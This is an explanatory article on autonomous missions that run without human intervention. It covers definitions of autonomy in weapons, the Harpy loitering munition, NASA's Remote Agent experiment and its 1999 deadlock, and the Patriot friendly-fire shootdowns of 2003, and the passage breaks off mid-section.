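# Missions carried out by several autonomous functions at once, without human intervention

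## What it means for a mission to run without human intervention

An autonomous mission is a bounded task that a machine carries out from beginning to end without anyone steering it, approving its choices, correcting it or calling it off. Engineers have wanted such missions because a spacecraft may be too far away for timely commands, an incoming missile may leave an air-defence crew only seconds to respond, and a drone pilot may lose the radio link to jamming. The idea is much older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the 1950s, could eventually pass target updates to weapons with no person in between. According to a history by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US military later fielded weapons that autonomously performed every function involved in an engagement.

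### Functions and missions

A mission has one objective, which people set. It begins at activation, when people hand the task over to the system, and ends in completion, abort or loss. During the mission the system performs several functions, such as navigating, recognising targets, choosing among them and handling its own faults. In a military mission, one function is engagement, the use of a weapon against a selected target.

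Researchers disagree about what makes a machine autonomous. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes three ways of classifying machines. Some writers classify them by the person's role, which is "in the loop" if the machine needs human input at some stage, "on the loop" if a person supervises and can step in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in. Others separate automatic, automated and autonomous systems by how sophisticated their decisions are, though experts dispute where the borders lie. SIPRI preferred to ask which functions a machine performs without human input, because it considered calling a whole system autonomous "imprecise, if not meaningless". For example, a drone that finds its own way to an area but waits for a person to pick the target has autonomy in navigation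 but not in target selection.

A system has mission-level autonomy when it performs every function the mission needs autonomously, so that no person intervenes between activation and the end of the mission. A drone that flies, searches, recognises and homes by itself, but waits for someone to press a button before it attacks, does not have mission-level autonomy, even though it has almost complete functional autonomy. The same is true of a system whose automatic functions are joined by hand. If recognition software marks a vehicle on a screen and a soldier types the vehicle's position into a guidance computer, the soldier is performing a function (deciding that the marked vehicle should become a target), even though the software on either side runs automatically.

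Mission-level autonomy depends on both the machine and the mission, so a machine that can complete one mission alone may be unable to complete another. Human intervention means input that changes what the system does, so a mission is still autonomous if an operator watches it throughout but gives no input.

### Two meanings of "simultaneous"

Describing a mission as several autonomous functions working simultaneously may mean that the functions run at the same moment. A drone in flight holds its course, processes camera images and checks its battery within the same second. SIPRI breaks each function down into sensing, deciding and acting, and notes that sensors can also monitor the system itself, such as its power or the state of its physical components. Fault handling therefore follows the same cycle, running alongside the other functions and often sharing their processor and power supply.

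"At once" may also mean that the functions are all autonomous in the same mission but act in turn. The usual military model of an attack is a sequence of this kind: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess (F2T2EA). The attacker detects something, establishes where and what it is, follows it as it moves, decides to attack it, chooses the means, attacks, and checks the effect. Each step uses the output of the previous one, and the sequence doesn't require any two functions to run simultaneously.

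In practice, a system can fit one meaning without the other. An airliner on autopilot runs navigation, engine control and fault monitoring in parallel, but the flight as a whole still depends on the pilots, who decide whether to divert. A landmine runs next to nothing in parallel. SIPRI gives its entire logic as one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on the mine lies between two values. Nobody intervenes after the soldier who armed it has left.

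Mission-level autonomy requires only that all the functions be autonomous in the same mission. Most vehicles also run functions in parallel, since an aircraft, for example, must keep flying while it searches.

### Harpy: a narrow machine that finishes alone

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is probably the clearest working example. It is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target and then crashes into it. The Harpy targets radars, which it locates by the radio energy they emit. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) lists the weapon's actions in order ("searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys") and calls it "fully autonomous". The brochure is advertising, but independent descriptions of how the weapon works agree on the essentials.

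A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on the ground or on a ship. It flies to a holding area and circles there for up to nine hours, according to Federico Borsari, an analyst writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The aircraft keeps itself within the area while its seeker, a radio receiver, simultaneously checks incoming signals. When a signal matches the preset frequency range, the system classifies the source as a target, selects it, dives and detonates. Steering and tracking run together during the dive because the seeker has to keep supplying a direction for the controls to follow.

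The Harpy carries out five of the six steps of F2T2EA. It cannot assess the result, because a successful attack destroys its only sensor, so someone else has to find out whether the radar was destroyed.

Before any of this, people chose the holding area and the range of radio frequencies, which together define the class of things the weapon may attack. They also chose when to launch, and the aircraft's endurance limits how long it can fly after that. They did not necessarily choose a target. IAI advertises that the Harpy "can be launched without prior intelligence on the target's location", so a crew may launch one without knowing whether there is a radar in the area.

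Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, drawing on the writer Paul Scharre, compares loitering munitions that attack radars with the American HARM, a homing missile aimed at the same kind of target. A person directs a homing missile, which then has only a short flight to find its target. A loitering munition has hours, and during that time the machine, rather than a person, searches for the target.

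The Harpy does not use learning. Borsari writes that all its stages are automated and that it cannot change its mission's rules. It can still complete a mission that would otherwise take a trained crew, mostly because the task is easy to define in terms a sensor can measure. According to SIPRI, the simplest control systems follow fixed if–then rules and succeed only where their sensors can observe everything that matters to those rules. A radar comes close to meeting that condition because it must transmit to work, and a receiver can measure the frequency. Recognising a military truck in a camera image is far harder. SIPRI cites an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for a human eye to notice, and the software relabelled it a library. The Harpy avoids most of that difficulty by searching only for radar signals, but it cannot find a radar that its crew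 has switched off.

Borsari argues that the Harpy should not count as fully autonomous because it does not learn. A person has defined its parameters, so its behaviour "remains predictable in nature". IAI and Scharre would both call it fully autonomous. The disagreement is about what the term means. Borsari takes full autonomy to include the capacity to learn and to change the rules, while Scharre takes it to mean searching, deciding and attacking with no person able to intervene. Scharre's usage is more helpful for asking whether anyone intervenes during the mission, because a fixed rule applied to the wrong radar does the same damage as a learned one. The Harpy's behaviour is also only partly predictable. The launch crew can predict that it will attack an emitter in a given band and area, but not which emitter will appear, when, or who will be standing next to it. Borsari accepts that a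 risk of collateral damage remains.

### What people still do

Before a Harpy is launched, people judge that enemy radars in the area are worth attacking that day, draw the boundary and set the frequencies. Afterwards, people have to establish what the weapon hit and whether it was the right target, and decide whether to send another. "Without human intervention" describes the flight in between. Given this human involvement, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, could write in 2012 that there are "no fully autonomous weapons systems as there are no fully autonomous sailors" (quoted by SIPRI).

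The board's remark is true but can mislead, because moving a decision earlier changes what kind of decision it is. An operator who programs a Harpy approves a category of target over an area for the length of a working day, whereas one who approves a strike is looking at a particular object at a particular moment. Bode and Watts (2023) centre their criticism on this difference in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that the types aimed at people and armoured vehicles could stay up for between 15 minutes and 6 hours and reach between 5 and 50 kilometres. At launch and while the munition searches, its specific target is unclear, and the situation on the ground may change before it strikes. Such a mission still involves human judgement, but that judgement is made earlier, is more general and rests on less information than it would if an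 operator approved the strike itself.

### Not needed, not permitted, not possible

"No human intervention" can describe three quite different situations, and writers on the subject often slide between them.

Human intervention may be unnecessary because the system can finish by itself, even though an operator has a working link and could stop it. Intervention may be forbidden even though it is feasible and perhaps useful. For example, a commander who orders radio silence to keep a launcher hidden bars the crew from using a working link. Or intervention may be impossible because there is no link, or because jamming or distance has cut it. SIPRI's "out of the loop" category and Scharre's definition both refer to this last situation.

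These conditions vary independently. A drone that loses its link partway through a mission and lacks a function needed to finish requires intervention but cannot receive it, so the mission fails. An operator with a working link to a fully capable machine may choose not to intervene. Two machines can behave identically but carry different risks, because a person who notices a mistake in time can prevent it only if intervention is both possible and permitted. Manufacturers sometimes advertise whether a person can intervene. IAI's Harpy brochure describes a "fire and forget" weapon and mentions no abort command. For a 50-kilogram munition that can use a camera as well as a radar seeker, IAI offers a choice between a person in the loop and fully autonomous operation, and lists the ability to abort and attack again.

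### What a system can do and what it may do

When a machine has such an option, inspecting it is not enough to tell how a given mission ran. SIPRI uses the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation depending on the mission, the surroundings and legal or policy limits. According to SIPRI, Azerbaijan used the Harop, another loitering munition, to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly in its human-in-the-loop mode.

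*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the American law and policy journal *Just Security*, gives a more recent example. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone could run the whole cycle while a person supervises. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. On that account, the Altius is capable of mission-level autonomy, but its users do not authorise it. Bode and Watts found the same pattern in many loitering munitions, which appear to have a latent ability to identify, select and strike targets alone, although manufacturers generally say that a human must approve. They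 worry that this ability may sooner or later be used.

Outsiders can rarely verify that a mission ran without human intervention. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon acted autonomously. Borsari notes that the UN panel offered no evidence for the autonomous mode, and an engineer who worked on the Kargu told him that it is not programmed to attack without human supervision. Whether a drone can attack autonomously, whether it was authorised to, and whether it did are separate questions, and in the Libyan case none of them has been publicly settled beyond dispute.

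The most widely cited official definitions, which are meant to address this, come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The department uses them to decide which weapons need a special senior review.

- An autonomous weapon system can, after activation, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its design lets an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
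- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only those individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The department defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend them to do. A drone like the Altius seems to satisfy both definitions. Elsewhere, the directive goes by intention, exempting a weapon from the senior review as semi-autonomous only if its users do not intend it to operate as an autonomous weapon in any mode.

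The Harpy counts as autonomous under the American definition because no operator has selected either the individual radar it attacks or a specific target group. The department defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and states that a general class or a type of target does not qualify. The Harpy's targets, radars in a band of frequencies, are a class. *Just Security* also concludes that the Harpy is autonomous, but qualifies this with "arguably".

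Other cases are harder to classify. *Just Security* imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't specify whether an operator has still selected the targets if the drones now search for the tanks one by one. The same weapon could be semi-autonomous at launch but no longer so on arrival.

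### Naming the functions

The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) were dissatisfied with definitions of this kind. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft from November, they argue that no single definition will work, and that people should start from a deliberately minimal definition and add the details their purpose requires.

They argue in part that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is too broad. They take the American definition as the model of a "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. Read literally, it covers trained combat dogs, as well as landmines and missile interceptors, which have existed for decades (the Pentagon's directive excludes mines by name, but the definition does not). It might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. Because the definition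 depends on what a weapon *can* do, a strict reader could also argue that a broken weapon is no longer autonomous and that rules about autonomous weapons no longer apply to it. The dog is a debating point, but the mines and interceptors are a real difficulty, because a regulator learns very little about them or about a roaming armed drone from a term that covers both.

Lundgren and Wood are equally critical of demanding definitions. Until 2022 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. They think this avoids the problem by definition. Their main target is a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which describes an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and possibly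 its own rules, and that is deployed to exert physical force. They object that under this definition an armed drone sent only to observe would cease to be an autonomous weapon until it was told to shoot. They also object that the definition leaves out electronic and cyber attack. Their most serious objection is that a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field could not pass the legal tests required of new weapons, so the definition prejudges the debate about legality.

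That last objection is partly unfair. In the wording that Lundgren and Wood quote, a system "may also" be able to change its rules, but it is only required to change its internal states. On an ordinary reading, any guidance computer that updates its estimate of where a target is does this. They are still right that a definition requiring learning or something like human understanding excludes the Harpy and the other machines that have been completing missions alone for decades.

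Lundgren and Wood's base definition covers machine-based weapons that, when they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation with no human input at the time. The user then adds terms to this definition. Some terms specify, for example, whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether its designers meant it to be lethal, or whether it operates in a swarm. The two terms that matter most for missions are the functions in which the system is autonomous and its level of autonomy in them. Lundgren and Wood suggest F2T2EA (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) as one way to list the functions. Listing them is useful because their risks differ. Lundgren and Wood observe that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified is much less troubling than one that finds the target and then passes the tracking to a person.

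A Harpy described in this way would be an anti-materiel weapon with full autonomy in finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging radar emitters, and none in assessing the result. This is more informative than "fully autonomous" because it shows where people come in. The template has one slot for the level of autonomy and one for a list of functions, but the paper stresses that a system may have different levels in different functions, so a careful user would have to fill in a level for each. The template also does not specify which scale of levels to use. Wood had made a similar argument earlier in the year with different co-authors. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) urges people to name the particular system and its use, because a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another.

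### Scales of autonomy, and "mission autonomy"

Engineers have tried to build a scale for autonomy. The best known attempt in robotics is Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, which a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed in the 2000s. It rates a system on its independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its environment. Combining the three is sensible, because a landmine would get the top score on a scale based on independence alone. The roboticist Sebastian Thrun, whom SIPRI quotes, proposed a related measure, based on how much the surroundings may vary in relation to how long the robot runs between failures.

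Scales of autonomy also have determined critics. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money because it drew attention away from the fact that people and machines always work as a joint system. This criticism has some merit. A single number would hide the fact that the Harpy is nearly independent of people but carries out a very simple mission, whereas three separate scores or a list of functions would show this.

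"Mission autonomy" has no agreed meaning. To an engineer, a system is autonomous with respect to a particular set of goals and has a control mechanism for reaching them. Vendors of uncrewed aircraft use "mission autonomy" for software that plans and directs tasks above the level of the flight controls, and a customer can buy such software and still require a person to approve some of its actions. Policy writers mostly care about who selects the target. The glossary of the Pentagon's directive has no entry for mission autonomy, and an unarmed drone that flew a complete reconnaissance mission alone would fall outside the directive. Contractors add to the confusion, according to *Just Security*, because they often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A buyer who hears that a drone has mission autonomy still has to ask which functions it performs alone and whether anyone will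 be able to stop it.

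## NASA's Remote Agent: planning, execution and fault diagnosis on one spacecraft in 1999

The Harpy can finish alone because its task is simple. Running a spacecraft takes many more functions, and in May 1999 NASA gave several of them at once to a program called Remote Agent, which controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for about 35 hours over two runs. The program met all its test objectives, but it stopped partway through the first run, with the probe's engine still firing, because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. NASA staff traced the failure to a few lines of code and published them, so readers can follow exactly how the fault arose even though each process followed its instructions.

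NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine and navigation by camera. Spacecraft operators normally write out every command and its execution time, then check the sequence against the operating rules before sending it. Remote Agent did part of this work on board. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues) lists the tasks it took over from people as generating activities, sequencing them, analysing the spacecraft's condition and recovering from failures. Operators gave Remote Agent goals instead of commands. The flight had only two goals, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000): spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

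### From a goal to a command

Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner and scheduler produced a plan from the goals for the coming period and the expected state of the spacecraft. The Executive turned the plan into commands for the ordinary flight software. The diagnosis program, Livingstone, used those commands and sensor readings to estimate the state of each component, and produced a recovery action when the Executive requested one.

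The probe works out its orbit by photographing asteroids with known positions. To plan for this goal, the planner first queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids and added a task for photographing them. Its model of the spacecraft required the camera to point at an asteroid during the pictures, so the planner also added a turn. It kept filling gaps this way until the plan was complete, undoing earlier choices whenever it could not continue. The model contained many such constraints. For example, the engine could thrust only if it was in standby immediately before and after, the probe held one direction throughout, and 2,416 watts were available. A plan took between 50 and 90 minutes to compute on the probe's 20-megahertz processor.

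The plan gave ranges of times, so a task could run a little late without disrupting the others. The Executive broke each task into individual commands as it carried out the plan, and ran several tasks in parallel as threads (sequences of instructions that a computer switches between). Each task could also lock a condition it depended on, such as the camera being on. If the condition failed, the Executive interrupted the tasks that relied on it and tried to restore the condition.

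Livingstone checked the results of commands against its models' predictions. When the Executive commanded a switch to turn on, for example, the model predicted that the switch's sensor would read "on" and that current would flow. If the readings differed, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of component states that would explain them, which might include a broken sensor on a working switch. It then searched for the most efficient way to reach a state that met the Executive's needs. The models were qualitative, and each component had an "unknown" failure mode for unforeseen faults.

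When a fault occurred, the Executive first tried Livingstone's suggested repairs, such as resetting a device or repeating a command, while the original task stayed active. If nothing worked, it discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the damage. If a problem was too serious for replanning, the software would wait for help from Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built Remote Agent with NASA's Ames Research Center.

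These functions had to be coordinated. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, the mechanisms that swivelled the engine and the solar panels both communicated with the main computer through one electronics board. Resetting the board might fix a fault in the engine's mechanism but would briefly cut off control of the panels. The choice of repair therefore depended on what else the plan needed at that moment.

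### What stayed with the ground

Remote Agent commanded only some of the probe's systems: the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control (which way the probe points) and a set of power switches. Two of the test objectives also called for operators to intervene from the ground, by changing the mission's goals and by sending commands to update Livingstone's estimate of the spacecraft's state. The experiment therefore demonstrated functional autonomy in planning, execution and diagnosis simultaneously on one spacecraft, but not mission-level autonomy.

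A single command, from the ground or from the probe's ordinary fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. The team set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the ordinary protection did. If it failed to fix a fault quickly enough, the ordinary protection would shut it down and take over. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that this kind of tight control persuaded the Deep Space 1 project it could easily take the spacecraft back. Even after the experiment, Bernard told the trade reporter McHale that NASA's leaders were not ready to give a program complete control of a spacecraft worth millions of dollars.

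### The experiment

The team had scheduled a 12-hour trial using a plan prepared on the ground, followed by a six-day test with planning on board. In March 1999 the project ruled out switching the camera off, because of temperature concerns, and limited thrusting to about 12 hours. The team compressed the six-day test into two days, which made planning harder because the gaps between activities disappeared and the planner had to backtrack more. Some turns also took over an hour, while earlier tests had assumed 20 minutes at most. The team reworked the scenario and ran 88 more tests around the moments when the shape of a plan would change. These tests uncovered two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of possible starting times. Then an unrelated fault on the probe used up a week, and the project skipped the 12-hour trial.

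The two-day run began on Monday 17 May, just after 11 in the morning in California. Almost at once, the planner's search diverged from the one the team had seen in ground tests. The team later found that the spacecraft and the ground test machine held different versions of a file of asteroid targets, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Its plan was correct. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort at the difference was "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy".

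The team could not count on real faults occurring during the test, so it simulated them by feeding Remote Agent false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes four simulated faults. On the Monday, the camera appeared to be stuck on, and when attempts to turn it off failed, the planner made a new plan that left it on. The other three faults came in a second run on the Friday. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, attributed a false reading to a sensor rather than to the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared stuck. In the last case, Livingstone could not tell which of two valves had jammed, but switching thrusters worked for either.

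The first run achieved about 70% of the objectives, and the second achieved the rest. The objectives were 13 capabilities that Remote Agent had to demonstrate, so meeting them all showed that it could do each one. This is much weaker evidence of how reliably it could do them, and real, unplanned faults occurred in both runs.

### Two threads waiting for each other

At about 7 on the Tuesday morning, some 20 hours into the run, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the ion engine. The cause was an exchange between two threads of the Executive. The first waited for an event, which can be called A, and then signalled an event B. The second waited for B and then signalled A. To avoid missing an A that arrived while it was busy, the first thread checked a counter that went up whenever A occurred, and waited only if the number had not changed. Havelund, Lowry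 and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, show how this could go wrong:

1. The first thread checks the counter, finds no new event and proceeds to wait.
2. Before the wait begins, the second thread signals A. The counter goes up, but the first thread has already checked it.
3. The first thread starts waiting for A, which has already happened.
4. The second thread waits for B, which the first will signal only after it wakes.

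Neither thread could ever continue, a condition called a deadlock. The code lacked a critical section, a kind of lock that would have stopped the computer from switching threads between the check and the wait. The blocked Executive could not carry out the rest of the plan, including the command to stop the engine.

The spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were still healthy. Livingstone, which was meant to handle faults, could not deal with this one because its models covered hardware such as switches, valves and sensors, not the Executive's threads, and it relied on the Executive to carry out any recovery.

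The timing that caused the failure never occurred in ground tests, although Muscettola, one of the developers, told JPL that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. Repeating a test helps less than one might expect with this kind of fault, because the tester does not control when the computer switches threads, which depends on what else is running. The spacecraft's environment also differed slightly from that of every test machine.

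### Stopping and resuming

The ground team could see from the probe's telemetry that Remote Agent was still running and had not abandoned its plan, which narrowed the problem to an unexpected halt in execution. The team used the Executive's ability to accept low-level commands to gather more information, and then ended the run. JPL puts its length at 29 hours, so the team probably took about nine hours between noticing the problem and stopping. It could afford to, because the probe was in no apparent danger. (JPL's release also credits Remote Agent with providing "all the clues" to the bug. The technical papers give a plainer account, in which people worked out the cause from telemetry and the code.)

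By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the missing critical section and written a patch. Overnight the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it thought the patch had not been tested enough. Any fix changes a system that has already been tested, and the team's own review board had been similarly cautious as the flight approached, rejecting six of the last ten proposed changes. The deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did.

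The Friday run avoided the deadlock but had a different fault. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. This made Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state wrong, and the Executive stopped the start-up sequence, which was correct given the information it had. The mismatch was harmless, and the run continued. Regularly resending the readings would have prevented the problem, but the team had judged this beyond the scope of an experiment. Bernard and colleagues reported in 2000 that nobody had established why the message was lost.

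### A known error in unchecked code

In April and May 1997, Havelund's group at Ames had already found the same kind of error in another part of the Executive by examining about 3,000 lines of its code with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker takes a simplified model of a program and explores every order in which its processes could take their steps, including orders that would almost never occur in a test. If an order violates a stated property, the tool prints the steps that led to the violation.

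Havelund and colleagues used SPIN to check two properties. Every task had to release its locks before ending, and whenever a locked condition failed, every task relying on it had to be terminated. SPIN exposed five errors: one broke the first property, three broke the second, and one only made some code run twice. In one of the serious errors, a process checked the locks and then went to sleep until something changed, so it missed any change that arrived between the two steps. Havelund and colleagues recommended putting both steps inside a critical section, the same fix that the flight code turned out to need in 1999.

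The error reached flight because developers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check had ended. Havelund's group aimed to evaluate the method rather than certify Remote Agent, and lacked the staff to check the whole program. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, although SPIN then needed at most 20 seconds for a search. NASA also held the experiment to a lower testing standard than regular flight software. The main tests focused on Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft and exercised the underlying engines, including the Executive, only incidentally.

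After the failure, the group tested whether its tools would have caught the bug. Starting on the Friday afternoon, some members read the Executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who did not know where the suspected error lay, modelled those lines, and by Sunday the model checker had reported the deadlock. The trial was only partly blind, because the group had heard that the failure involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The trial is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that one would have found the bug unprompted in the full program. If the checker had found nothing, the code could still have contained an error, because the group simplified it by hand without proving that the simplification preserved every error.

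A programming mistake caused the deadlock; the planner's plan was sound and the engine worked. Testing either thread alone could not have revealed the mistake, because each thread followed its instructions and the fault depended on the order in which the two took their steps. Separate functions that wait for each other's signals can fail in the same way, and each added function creates more combinations to check. The mistake did the mission little harm because the ground team still had a working link to the probe, hours to think, and a command to shut the program down. If the deadlock had happened during the asteroid photography earlier in the same run, when the probe could not communicate with Earth, the team would not have learned of it until contact resumed.

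### Planning on Mars

NASA now uses on-board planning routinely, in a more limited form. Its Perseverance rover on Mars has run On Board Planner since 5 October 2023. Operators previously fixed the time of each activity in advance, but the planner now reschedules when, for instance, an activity fails or ends early. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) credits the planner with significantly reducing the rover's idle time. Scientific productivity rose by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026). According to slides from JPL (2025), the planner saves computing time by not backtracking when it places activities. Backtracking had caused most of the late problems with Remote Agent's planner.

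People still choose what the Perseverance rover does and check much of it beforehand. In December 2025 the rover made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned on Earth. Engineers first ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The asteroid-mining company AstroForge, by contrast, plans a spacecraft that would receive no commands from Earth after separating from its rocket, as Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*.

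## The Patriot missile system in 2003: automatic functions under human supervision

The Remote Agent team had time to take about nine hours between noticing a fault and ending the run. The crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main defence against incoming missiles, may have a minute or less. Patriot can carry out an engagement automatically while its crew watches and can stop it, so it counts as an operator-supervised weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, the system misidentified the aircraft and so did the people supervising it.

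### From a radar echo to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station, a van where two people run the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar detects objects and keeps a track of each one, which is a running record of its position and movement. A computer then classifies each object by comparing its flight with stored criteria. The classes that mattered in 2003 were aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles (short-range rockets such as the Scud) and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

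The battery also checks whether the object is friendly. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should send back the right reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply.

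The computer identifies each track from its IFF result, location, speed and radio emissions, then ranks the threats. After launch, the interceptor flies towards a calculated interception point, receives course corrections by radio and finally follows the target with its own radar, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains.

The crew can choose how much of this to leave to the computer, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Operators can identify each track manually or let the computer do it. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer picks out and ranks the threats, but an operator must order each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it.

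### How automatic mode became the default

The logic behind Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls learning this from one of the contractor's engineers. Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded airspace, where a computer is more likely to misclassify what it detects. Hawley's early studies found the engagement logic too "brittle" for this, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

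Crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scuds came in too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army was very pleased with the result, but one Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew while the computer ran without a reboot. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against reliance on automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to operate the system. CSET found that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

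### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, describes how a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no response. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both of its crew instantly.

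The first error was in classification. The system's stored criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado matched them. The inquiry board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the known threat from Iraq.

Several cross-checks might still have caught the error. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's encrypted query, but it had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit did not display certain power failures, so the aircrew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery could also have sent an unencrypted query in a mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it did not have the codes loaded. The battery's crew could not easily compare its picture of the sky with anyone else's, because its communications equipment was still on the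 way from the United States and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first detection and the final classification, but neither source explains the gap. The board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more reliable for the episode as a whole. It also concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. A minute may therefore have been enough, but only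 for a crew with a reason to wait, and this crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. Its account is more convincing because narrower criteria, having the missing codes, or a better link to headquarters might each have saved the aircraft even with a failed transponder.

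Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. The Patriot's crew had reportedly left the system in automatic mode and taken cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the computer could not complete an engagement until someone made a launcher ready.

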